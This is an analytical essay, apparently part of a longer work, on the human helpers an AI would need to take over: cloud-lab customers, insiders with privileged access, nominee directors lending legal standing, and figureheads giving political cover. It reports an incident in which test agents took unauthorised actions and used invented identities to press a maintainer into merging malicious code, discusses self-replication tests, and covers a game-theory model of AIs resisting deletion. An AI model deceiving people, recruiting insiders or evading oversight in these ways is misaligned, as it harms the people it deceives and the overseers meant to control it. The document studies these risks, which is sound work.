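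An AI that orders experiments from a cloud laboratory doesn't have to find a technician, but it does have to become a customer. Customers can be screened by checking who they are and whether they have a legitimate reason for their order. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* explains that a seller learns from a DNA order both what someone wants and who wants it. The seller can refuse a dangerous order before it ships and report a suspicious buyer. Cloud laboratories can do the same, and can also examine the procedure they are asked to run.

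Checking the order alone may not be enough. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so filters that look for dangerous content will miss new threats. They propose three levels of identity checks for users of biological AI tools, modelled on banks' rules against money laundering, which require banks to find out who their customers are because a transfer alone doesn't show whether the money comes from crime.

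A customer who passes such a check must be a person or institution that the provider can question and hold responsible. An AI has no such standing, so it would have to order in the name of a person or company. Automation therefore replaces several trained laboratory workers with one accountable customer. That customer could be someone with no scientific skill, which makes the role easier to fill. But the order also leaves a record that leads to an identifiable person, which an errand for an anonymous customer might not.

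The difficulty of using a cloud laboratory currently provides a second check. Providers' engineers discuss each project with the customer and, according to the forum post, will probably ask about its purpose. An agent like EstiMate reduces the need for these conversations. If ordering becomes as easy as the companies hope, formal screening will have to replace the engineers' questions.

Screening is far from universal. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes two decades in which the American government and companies mostly reacted to events. Worldwide, many DNA providers have no explicit duty to screen (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that most, but not all, cloud laboratories screened orders. Cloud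 laboratories also create problems for export controls, because a customer abroad can have an experiment done without importing the equipment (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025, *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*).

A RAND report from August 2026 recommends nine overlapping measures to restrict sensitive information, control access to materials, detect misuse and deter attackers (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants tiered access to biological data, so that legitimate scientists can still use the most sensitive sets. She says AI's biological capabilities are advancing very fast but have not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. AI companies can also restrict access. In the same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a step towards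 new drugs, and said that the general public cannot use its most capable model for such work.

Most of these measures assume the danger comes from a human customer. They would work less well against a misaligned AI that a legitimate customer had put in charge of its research. OpenAI would pass any identity check, and in its collaboration with Ginkgo it let GPT-5 choose the mixtures. If a model in that position had been pursuing a goal other than cheap protein, checking the customer's identity would not have revealed it. The template would have given better protection, because it limited GPT-5 to a short list of ingredients in one kind of experiment. Ginkgo introduced it to keep the designs workable, but similar limits could also serve as a safety measure. They would make the AI less useful for open-ended research, so companies will be tempted to relax them.

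### Machines based on biology

Laboratories could also matter to a takeover by producing the small, self-copying machines that Cotra suggested might replace robots. In her debate with Lee, she imagined that AIs far more intelligent than any person would develop these machines by directing humans and robots in laboratory research. The machines might be microscopic or smaller, and might use energy more efficiently than conventional robots.

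Living things show that small machines can copy themselves from common materials. But an AI also needs chips and electricity, and no known organism does anything like making a chip. The new machines would have to supply both themselves, build larger machines to do it, or provide a completely different kind of computer.

Lee thinks this might require a different technological paradigm, and so doubts the timing. Cotra finds it hard to argue that a faster route is very unlikely. She says they disagree about how quickly very intelligent systems could discover radically new technology. Evidence about today's robots has little bearing on that question, so Lee could be right about hands and repairs but wrong about how long AIs will need people.

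How long research takes depends heavily on how many experiments have to happen one after another. GPT-5's last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, although most of the reactions needed only 20 hours. Suppose that inventing a self-copying machine took 1,000 rounds, each depending on the results of the one before. This would take about 55 years at 20 days a round, or less than three years at one day a round. An AI clever enough to need only 100 rounds would finish in about five and a half years even at the slower pace.

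More robots would speed up experiments that can run side by side, but not those that must wait for earlier results. Better automation could bring 20 days closer to one, but not much below one if the materials need a day to react or grow. To go faster still, the AI would have to learn more from each experiment or predict results without experiments. Yudkowsky's argument that one deceived person could be enough assumes an AI could skip almost all of the experiments, whereas Lee's estimate of decades implies it would need a great many.

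Even on Cotra's route, the AI would need laboratories during the years before it had its new machines. Unless robots had already taken over the work, it would depend on people to load the plates, prepare the ingredients and find out why a liquid won't flow. It would also still need power stations and chip factories, and everyone who works in them.

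## People with privileged access

A power station or a laboratory needs most of its staff for their labour, but a few matter more for what their employer lets them do. A thousand electricians hired through an advertisement could wire a data centre, but none could log in to its computers unless someone with the right account let them.

People with privileged access can lend an outsider their permissions, their physical presence in a closed building, or the trust of their colleagues. Anthropic offered outsiders all three, for a good purpose, when it invited six METR researchers to assess its safety practices in October 2026. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, says that Anthropic gave them company laptops, internal tools and office space, and encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.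 Staff might have ignored that encouragement, because an administrator can't make people trust a newcomer by changing a setting, as they can with permissions.

A single person with privileged access could be more useful to an AI than a thousand workers without it, but the AI could not hire that person on an open market, because few people have the particular access it needs. For most wiring jobs, an employer turned down by one electrician can call another. But perhaps a dozen people can approve a change to a particular bank's payment software, and an AI that needed the change would have to persuade, deceive or coerce one of them.

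### What access opens

What an insider's help is worth, and for how long, depends on what it opens.

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without its developer. An insider who leaked the weights would have to help only once, and closing the insider's account wouldn't undo the leak.

Access to a computing cluster, a large group of linked chips, would let an AI run more copies of itself or train a new model, but only until the owner closed the account or cut the power. An insider's help would therefore have to continue, or at least go unnoticed.

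Industrial controls are the computers that open valves in a waterworks or adjust the output of a power station. These are the cyber-physical systems that RAND considered essential in its extinction study. Operators usually hold permissions for only one site, so an AI that relied on insiders to control a country's electricity might need one at every large plant, or a few at the centres that coordinate the grid.

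Armed forces divide authority over weapons more strictly than most companies divide authority of any kind. The best-known example is the rule that two people must act together to launch a nuclear missile. Those two people also wait for an order, and whether soldiers obey an order depends more on legitimacy than on access.

### How divided authority changes the number of helpers

An AI needs one helper if any administrator can open a system alone, two if two must approve, and one in each department if the approvals must come from different departments. The more people hold the permission, the more likely it is that at least one of them would help.

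Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of helping, whether willingly or by mistake, independently of the others:

| People who hold the permission | Number who must act together | Chance that enough of them would help |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 | 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.1% |

A two-person rule cuts the AI's chances to less than half of what they were in the large group and to about a fiftieth in the small one. The percentages are illustrative, and they overstate the AI's chances because it would not know whom to approach and anyone it misjudged could report it.

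People with privileged access aren't independent of one another. Two colleagues at neighbouring desks may believe the same false story. Two copies of one AI model are an extreme case. If a company lets one copy write a change and another approve it, whatever made the first write something harmful could make the second accept it, so requiring both copies might protect the company little better than requiring one.

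### Access that companies give to AI agents

An AI that already had an insider's access would not need a human insider to help it. Companies are giving AI agents accounts and permissions for ordinary commercial reasons, and on this view they are themselves removing the need for that human helper.

AI developers have gone furthest in automating this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. At Google, AI generated half of new code, according to an Alphabet earnings call cited in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

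In one of Anthropic's examples, a routine upgrade to a cluster had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, so an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting after another on the running jobs, found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. An AI outside the company would have had to deceive or recruit someone like this engineer to get the access that Claude was given to fix the crashes.

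Anthropic, which sells AI agents, reports that 57% of the organisations it surveyed use them for multi-stage work, including 16% that use them for processes spanning several teams. An agent that works across teams will often need permissions from more than one of them, which could undo some of the protection that separate departments provide.

Agents can also gain access faster than people. An employer may check a new administrator's references and wait months before trusting her with anything sensitive, but it can give an agent an account in an afternoon and then run a thousand more copies with the same permissions.

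Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that AI agents gained access to other organisations' systems in 2026 without an insider's help, as OpenAI's models did at the startup Hugging Face.

### Writing code and having authority to release it

The share of code an AI writes is a poor measure of its authority. A speechwriter may draft nearly all of a minister's speeches, but the minister can still refuse to give one. At Anthropic, engineers direct Claude's work and review the code.

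A better measure is how much of a task an AI completes. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale Anthropic uses, developed by the research group Epoch AI. It runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it, tests the solution and deploys it with no human involved. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August 2026, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. Anthropic said Claude had not reached AL5 in any of the work it measured.

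METR reached a similar view after investigating for 11 weeks how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that human researchers remain in control and mostly use the models as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger part.

Chan and colleagues propose that companies record which actions an agent can take without asking anyone, which none of these figures shows. These "AI permission lists" would state what human approval, if any, an agent needs for actions such as changing the code that customers rely on, starting a training run, releasing a model or opening sensitive data. They think this is fairly feasible, because a company that uses agents must already have decided what to permit. Publishing the details is harder, since a precise list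 could reveal a company's weaknesses.

Lists of the actions agents can take without a person's approval would be the most direct evidence on whether agents have replaced insiders. If an agent can write code but a person must release it, an AI still needs that person's approval, which it no longer needs once the agent can release the code itself.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete list would have a gap, because a company may require human approval on paper while its staff approve everything they see. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it act without approving each step more often than new users do. They also interrupt it more often, so they are still paying attention. But they can interrupt an action only after it has started, which is too late if it takes a second and can't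 be undone.

The volume of code makes careful review harder. A typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, so reviewing every line with the same attention would take eight times as long. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude.

Anthropic has added an automated Claude reviewer, which reads every proposed change before it can merge. The company's test on past changes found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website, all of which people had missed. This is good evidence that the reviewer helps as an extra check, but much weaker evidence that it could replace a human gatekeeper, because the engineers who wrote those bugs were not trying to hide them.

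### Why an agent's access is worth less than an employee's

Chan and colleagues point out that companies can feasibly monitor AI agents constantly, whereas doing so with employees is impractical and socially unacceptable. They add that agents leave extensive records of their work.

Anthropic screens every action that agents on this platform take before they carry it out. The Business Times reports that it made more than a billion of these decisions in August 2026 and blocked more than 21,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. These figures don't measure how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones got through. A separate system examines the records afterwards. Mint reports that it flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of these, or roughly one in 2,000, reach a person.

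If the screening works, an AI with its own account could still want a human insider, because an employee can do things that no monitor checks first and can ask colleagues for favours in person. This help would be narrower than a full set of permissions but still valuable.

Outsiders have trouble judging whether the screening works. METR's earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's own report. METR's researchers saw much more for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclosed which kinds of evidence were missing, but readers have to take much of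 the reasoning on trust.

### The maintainer who refused

In a case from the summer of 2026, an AI agent could do the technical work but lacked one person's permission. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models in late July. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

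In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but only its maintainers can accept them. The agent invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

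The agent had internet access and could write the code, so a human gatekeeper was the remaining obstacle. It looked for a human helper without being told to, which makes it less speculative that an AI might seek out insiders. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe.

The test conditions were unusual, though, so ten runs out of 122 is not an estimate of how often agents would do this in ordinary use. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by permitted means, although agents misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agent thought the people it contacted were part of a test. The account comes almost entirely from the institute, which declined interview requests from Scientific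 American.

One refusal is also weak evidence about how other maintainers would react. Many are volunteers who review strangers' code in their spare time. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on "human vigilance" rather than a technical barrier. An AI that tried many projects would need only one careless maintainer, though each attempt would give someone a chance to raise the alarm.

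### Keys, isolated networks and checks in person

Some access still requires physical presence. Someone has to turn the key in a mechanical lock, and some computer systems accept a command only when a person plugs in or touches a small security device. A guard may compare a visitor's face with a badge before letting them in. Robots could turn keys and press buttons, but somebody would first have to give a robot the key and let it through the gate.

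Isolated networks, which have no connection to the internet, keep out an AI that can act only online. They are common where a mistake could do serious damage, such as in military systems and some industrial plants. An AI outside such a network would need a person to carry something in. But isolation gives no protection against a model that the operators have installed inside. They might install one for ordinary reasons, such as finding faults faster or helping tired night-shift staff.

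These barriers involve few people at each site, perhaps one or two on a shift, but the sites are scattered and the people are hard to replace. The barriers also slow legitimate work, so a company that wants its agents to work through the night has a reason to drop a step that requires someone to come in and touch a device. How long people keep this part of the role therefore depends on which delays organisations will tolerate, as well as on what robots can do.

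Automation could also leave fewer people with authority. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI development needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people who face few checks could end up making decisions about dangerous capabilities. In the example above, cutting the number of holders from a hundred to five made it much less likely that any of them would help. But each of the five would be more valuable to an AI and would have fewer colleagues to notice something odd. Chan and colleagues also think the number of researchers might hold steady or rise before full automation, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

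### Taking permissions back

An organisation that gives an agent access can also take it away, which is a serious objection to the claim that deployment has made insiders unnecessary. A human insider who has changed sides may keep helping in secret, but an agent whose account is closed can't use it again. Organisations withdrew access in 2026. Ghaffary reports that OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face incident. When AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, the institute ended all the evaluation runs within an hour and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

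These cases show that owners can act quickly and will accept some loss, but that they act after something has gone wrong. The agents AISI was testing had begun their unsanctioned actions on 25 July, up to three days before the alert. AISI detected them through general security monitoring because it had no system for monitoring the evaluation in real time, and it is now building one. Three days would be long enough for many one-off uses of access. Closing an account would stop an AI from using a cluster, but it would not recover weights that had already been copied elsewhere.

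As with robots, withdrawal works only if the AI doesn't control the off switch, and someone must also be willing to use it. An insider could help an AI by ignoring an alarm, which takes less nerve than handing over a password and is easier to excuse.

A pause could also greatly reduce output. In METR's informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. Taken literally, losing all AI would cut their output by about 92%. People tend to overrate such gains. When Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in March, the company itself thought the true effect was somewhat smaller.

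A company that pauses its newest model can go back to an older one. How well that works depends partly on whether its engineers can still do the work the older model can't. One Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* had not personally written any code for about five months.

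## People who lend legal and financial standing

An employer can give an AI agent a password, but someone with legal standing has to sign the lease for the building that houses the computers. Signing takes a minute and no technical skill, but the signer's role lasts as long as the lease, because the landlord will hold the signer responsible whenever the rent is late.

### Personhood, identity, money and liability

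An AI lacks up to four things that it would need to open a bank account or own a warehouse, and having one of them doesn't guarantee the others.

The first is legal personhood. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman 2026) describes the dominant theory, under which a legal person is anything with legal rights or duties, including companies, towns and ships. Under a rival "bundle" theory, personhood is a cluster of separate capacities, such as holding basic rights or being liable, so a legislature could give an AI some of them and withhold the rest.

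Verified identity is evidence that ties a customer to a particular human being. A company is a legal person, but a bank will still ask which people own and run it. Control of money is the practical power to move it, which is separate from legally owning it. A thief with a stolen card, for example, has control without ownership. Liability means that a court can punish someone or make them pay.

| | Legal personhood | Verified identity | Control of money | Liability |
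|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | The tenant must be a human or an organisation with legal standing | Landlords usually check, but practice varies | Someone must pay the rent | The landlord needs someone to sue if the rent stops |
| Bank account | The holder must have legal standing | The law requires banks to check | Anyone with the login can move money | The holder answers for debts and misuse |
| Lawsuit | Normally only a legal person can sue or be sued | The court must know who the parties are | The parties need money for fees and any award | The court decides who is liable |

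Luna, the AI agent that managed Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, had only one of the four. It could spend its budget, but Andon Labs supplied the other three.

### One director behind many companies

A helper would probably lend standing by serving as director of a company that rents the building, holds the account and owns the equipment. A director who acts on someone else's behalf is called a nominee. Many nominees do this legally for a fee, and some know very little about the business.

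This role needs few people because one person can direct many companies. In the 1990s, some residents of Sark, a Channel Island with a population of about 600, were each directors of more than a thousand British companies. An English court disqualified one of them because one person can't supervise that many companies.

Each added company also gives a bank, a tax office or a registry another reason to investigate the director. If each company had an independent 1% chance of an inquiry each year, and an inquiry into one exposed all the others, a director of a hundred companies would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year. An AI that needed many companies for a long time would therefore have reason to use more than one nominee director.

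Nominees could also cheat the AI. If a director emptied the company's account, the AI might threaten the director or stop paying them, but it would have no legal claim to the money and could hardly go to the police. The AI would therefore need the director to stay honest, or at least ignorant, for as long as the company mattered.

### Money without a bank account

Control of money is the easiest of the four to supply without a person. Any person or program with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend what is in it. Creating a wallet doesn't require a bank, a name or a signature.

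A cryptocurrency wallet only lets an AI pay people who accept cryptocurrency. Most landlords, electricity companies and employees want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert between the two generally have to identify their customers. Stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies pegged to a currency such as the dollar, are more convenient for paying bills, but the companies that issue the largest ones can freeze them. The AI also cannot sue a supplier that takes its payment and delivers nothing.

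In 2025, Visa, Mastercard and Google each announced ways for an AI agent to pay on a customer's behalf, and OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched one for purchases inside ChatGPT. Google's system uses signed digital records, called mandates, to prove what the customer authorised. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released a system that lets software pay for an online service in stablecoins without first opening an account with the seller.

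Most systems that let AI agents make purchases without a person approving each one still assume that the agent is using the card or account of a human or company. Krook likewise notes that a user has to supply a card or login before an agent can hire people through online marketplaces. If a company had already trusted a misaligned AI with its payments, the company would fill this role from the start, as a deceived helper that had done nothing unusual.

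### Companies with few or no humans in them

An AI that could control a company with no people in it would have legal personhood indirectly, through the company. In a 2014 article, the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law already allows this. In a limited liability company (LLC), the owners, called members, can write most of the rules themselves. In Bayern's scheme, a founder writes rules that commit the company to do whatever a piece of software decides, and leaves. The software then controls a legal person, provided the company survives its last member's departure.

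Bayern's argument is weakest where the founder leaves the LLC without members, because many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had none for a set period, often 90 days. Lawyers disagree about whether the company's agreement can override this rule. No court seems to have upheld a memberless LLC, so the argument still rests on his reading of the statutes.

Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, took the argument further in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He defined an algorithmic entity as a legal entity that an algorithm controls, with no human above it. He argued that most countries' company forms would allow such entities, and that governments, especially in the United States, often can't tell who controls the companies they register. If he is right about the second point, the AI has little need for Bayern's manoeuvre, because an ordinary company with a passive director would look normal to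 the registry and carry less legal risk.

The closest registries have come to giving software its own legal standing is accepting decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO is a group that keeps its rules and funds in programs on a blockchain, a ledger shared across many computers. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021, and its registry accepted the first, American CryptoFed DAO, that July. In 2024, the state added a nonprofit form for DAOs with at least 100 members. Wyoming's laws let software carry out the decisions of a group of people, which falls well short of giving legal standing to software with no people behind it.

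Courts have recognised decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) mainly to hold someone liable. In 2022, a federal court in California let a US financial regulator sue Ooki DAO as an unincorporated association, although it had never registered as a company. Nobody appeared in court to defend it, and in 2023 the court imposed a penalty of more than $600,000. A DAO can therefore be held liable without having sought legal standing, and its members may then be personally liable too.

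Courts have been firmer when someone claims a legal role for the AI itself. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents that named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. An American appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 ruled that an inventor must be human. South Africa's patent office granted him a patent in 2021, but it doesn't examine the substance of applications, so the grant is poor evidence that a South African court would accept an AI as an inventor.

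Holding a job title is also different from holding a legal office. The Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions AI-powered robots that companies have appointed as chief executives. A company can give that title to anything, but every director of a Delaware corporation must be human, and a British company needs at least one human director.

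### Laws against AI personhood

American states have started to rule out AI personhood before any court grants it. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* points out that AI systems are not legal persons under current US law, so the new laws mostly prevent them from becoming legal persons later.

Utah has the clearest ban on legal personhood for AI. Since May 2024, *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), part of the Utah Code, has barred any governmental entity from granting or recognising it. The ban also covers land, plants, weather and nonhuman animals. The code defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so a Utah court couldn't compromise by giving an AI the status of a company.

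In June, The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counted at least nine states that had introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. It lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as having enacted theirs, but North Dakota doesn't really belong there. As Liebman explains, the state's legislature replaced the proposed ban with a general definition of "person" before passing the bill.

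Tennessee does belong there, because its bill, which The Regulatory Review listed as pending, became law in April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. The tracker's summary states that "person" in Tennessee's statutes no longer includes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. The law firm Orrick describes a wider exclusion that also covers "human being", "life" and "natural person", which is closer to the bill its sponsors announced. The difference hardly matters for leases and bank accounts, since both versions exclude AI from being a person.

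Other states have bills in progress. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March. Missouri's would deny AI any form of legal personhood and bar it from being a spouse, according to the Missouri House of Representatives' summary, *HB 1769*. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

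These laws have little to do with takeover. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and legal experts worry companies could escape responsibility by blaming an AI that counted as a person. The worry is sensible if the AI has no money of its own, because an injured customer who won a judgment against it couldn't collect.

The bans would preserve the need for a human signer but would not make signers hard to find. Liebman also observes that Idaho and Utah deny personhood to every nonhuman candidate except the corporation, and he cites an article by Linda Halsey arguing that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that AI operates. An AI that ran a Utah company through a compliant director would not need legal personhood of its own there. Ohio's bill addresses more of the problem because, according to *Most States Are Regulating AI Despite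 President Trump's Opposition to State-Level Laws*, it would deny AI systems legal rights as managers, property owners and spouses.

Rules about who owns and runs companies probably matter more than personhood laws. Britain made identity checks compulsory for new company directors in November 2025 and gave existing directors about a year to comply. In March 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted American companies from a rule requiring them to report their real owners. An identity check makes it harder to invent a director, but a real person who has been deceived or paid will pass it using their own identity. Banks and cloud laboratories that screen their customers have the same problem.

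### What agents can do online by themselves

Digital agency is an AI's ability to act for itself online by holding accounts, making payments, signing up for services, negotiating and running software. An AI with enough digital agency might operate for a while without legal or financial standing, much as a person without papers can live in a city for years.

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, an early test of the abilities a model would need to copy itself and survive without its developer's help. These are obtaining resources, getting hold of its own weights, copying itself onto other computers and staying there. The researchers tested five models on 86 tasks in 20 groups. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine groups when the researchers counted only the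 hardest version of each task.

One success in ten attempts is a generous standard. A model that succeeded only 7% of the time would have about an even chance of meeting it if its attempts were independent. Allowing ten attempts may be realistic for renting a server, where a failure has few consequences, but not where a failed attempt alerts the provider. The institute concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they were improving quickly.

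The models could rent computing power from cloud providers, but struggled with the identity checks that financial services require. So in early 2025, a human could still help them by supplying a verified identity, and the researchers warned that human assistance might be enough to close the remaining gaps.

Those results predate December 2025, when the institute reported that two newer models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests. It still thought an attempt was unlikely to work in real conditions, and no model had spontaneously tried to replicate. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in July 2026 invented several identities, but an identity for a software project is far easier to invent than one that a bank will accept.

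Agents that scored better on these tests would have less need for a human to open accounts. They still wouldn't have legal personhood or bear liability, so an agent that opened an account under a false name could lose everything in it as soon as the provider noticed.

### The case for giving AIs property and contracts

Legislatures could deliberately end AIs' dependence on people for legal standing by giving AIs standing of their own. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this would make people safer, and their argument doesn't depend on AIs being conscious or deserving anything. They want AIs to have the private-law rights that companies already have to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm.

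They start from the AI's position today. An AI is property, so its owner may copy, alter or delete it. An owner whose AI shares 40% of the owner's goals has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80%. The misaligned AI can expect this, so it has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model the situation as a game in which each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disempower the other for good, or ignores the other. The first number in each cell is the AIs' payoff and the second is the humans':

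| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AIs, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring the humans. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if they had ignored each other.

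Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted. A right not to be deleted wouldn't help reliably either. The AI's owner could keep it in existence but give nearly all its computers to a successor, and humans would always be tempted to withdraw a right that burdened them without benefiting them. The two sides could promise not to attack each other, but nobody could enforce the promise, because no court would survive a successful attack.

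Courts can enforce small bargains, however. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing power to use as it liked. If it had contract and property rights, it could sue for the computing power and keep it. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. This is far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends trade that could otherwise continue. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than 5,000 and would have been worse off attacking at the start.

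That result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting (counting later gains for less) and write that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each round carries a small chance that trade will end for some other reason, the expected total is 3 divided by that chance. The total exceeds 5,000 only if the chance is below 0.06% a round, and above that limit no number of rounds is enough. With one trade a day, the limit is about a 20% chance a year that trade will end, which seems tolerable. With one trade a year, it is 0.06% a year, and nobody could promise an AI that much stability. Trades that grew more valuable over time would raise the limit, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to become enormous.

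Even when trade benefits both sides more than conflict, peace isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects the other to attack still does best by attacking first. Salib and Goldstein accept this, but they think granting the rights would signal that humans intend to cooperate.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone worse than you at a job if your own time is worth more elsewhere. They imagine an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its servers with robots, but running them would take computing power away from finding primes, so it hires people instead. This works if the AI is short of chips, since people don't need chips to live. They concede that if it is short of energy, it would do better to take the power stations and let people starve.

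### What those rights would remove

The obvious objection is that an AI with these rights would no longer need a person to sign on its behalf. It could rent a warehouse, employ technicians and buy robots in its own name, with no human director who could steal its money. The rights would also help it replace people in other roles, because it could spend what it earned from trading with humans on machines that made that trade unnecessary.

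Salib and Goldstein worry that an AI strong enough to threaten humanity, but not to win without heavy losses, could use its rights to become so strong that it no longer fears a fight or gains from trade. But they argue that such an AI would have attacked anyway without rights, so at worst, rights would postpone the conflict and make it deadlier. They think an AI too weak to be dangerous would remain too weak even with property.

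The reply says little about the AIs for which human helpers matter most, those that need only more resources to become dangerous. It doesn't count these AIs as weak, because they could already try to get the resources by persuading people or making promises. But those attempts might fail. A human nominee might refuse, steal the money or talk to a journalist, and each of those failures gives people a chance to stop the AI. Giving AIs rights would remove these chances. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often people would refuse or report a request they didn't understand, which can't be worked out from a game whose only two players are "humans" and "AIs".

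Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs might have to disclose how they used their computing power, accept monitoring, and get human oversight before improving their own abilities. An AI that broke a rule could lose money or the right to trade, which would deter only an AI that has something to lose. Salib and Goldstein would also withhold rights to privacy, self-improvement and reproduction, since an AI that could copy itself freely might soon outnumber its trading partners.

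A debate on the Effective Altruism Forum raises doubts about whether AIs would keep to such duties. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that even a human-level AI that wanted only to make paperclips would do better to buy them openly than to steal and risk deactivation. A commenter replied that this would hold only while crime was likely to fail, and that an AI allowed to own property would still gain by breaking the remaining rules whenever it thought no one would notice. The commenter added that people follow rules mostly because they want to fit in, and that there is little reason to expect AIs to want the same.

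A legislature could try to get the benefits of trade while keeping a human in a position to refuse. For example, it might let an AI own property only through a supervised account that a human trustee could freeze at any moment. But the AI would then have less reason to expect trade to continue, and that expectation was supposed to make peace more attractive than attack.

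## People who provide legitimacy and political cover

Governing requires a great many people to obey, so it depends on legitimacy, which is their belief that whoever gives the orders has the right to give them.

In the early twentieth century, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that lasting rule depends on people believing that their rulers have a right to command. He accepted that people often obey out of habit, fear or self-interest, but thought these motives too unreliable on their own. Rulers therefore claim a right to command. The claim may rest on tradition, as in a hereditary monarchy, on devotion to an exceptional person, or on rules about who holds which office. Most modern states rely mainly on rules. A tax inspector obeys the finance minister because of the minister's office, and would obey a successor from another party the next day.

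A minister who signed whatever an AI drafted would be useful to the AI, because its orders would reach an inspector through the usual channels and look like any others. The minister would be giving the AI political cover, perhaps while thinking of it only as a good adviser, and the inspector would be obeying someone who really was in office.

Providing political cover takes far fewer people than carrying out a government's orders. One figurehead can front for a whole government, but a country of 50 million with three police officers per 1,000 people would have 150,000 police, as well as its soldiers, judges and tax inspectors. Robots could do some of a police officer's work. They would make poor figureheads, because a figurehead is useful only if other people accept him, though an AI might need only one human in that role.

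### Cortés's allies and British India

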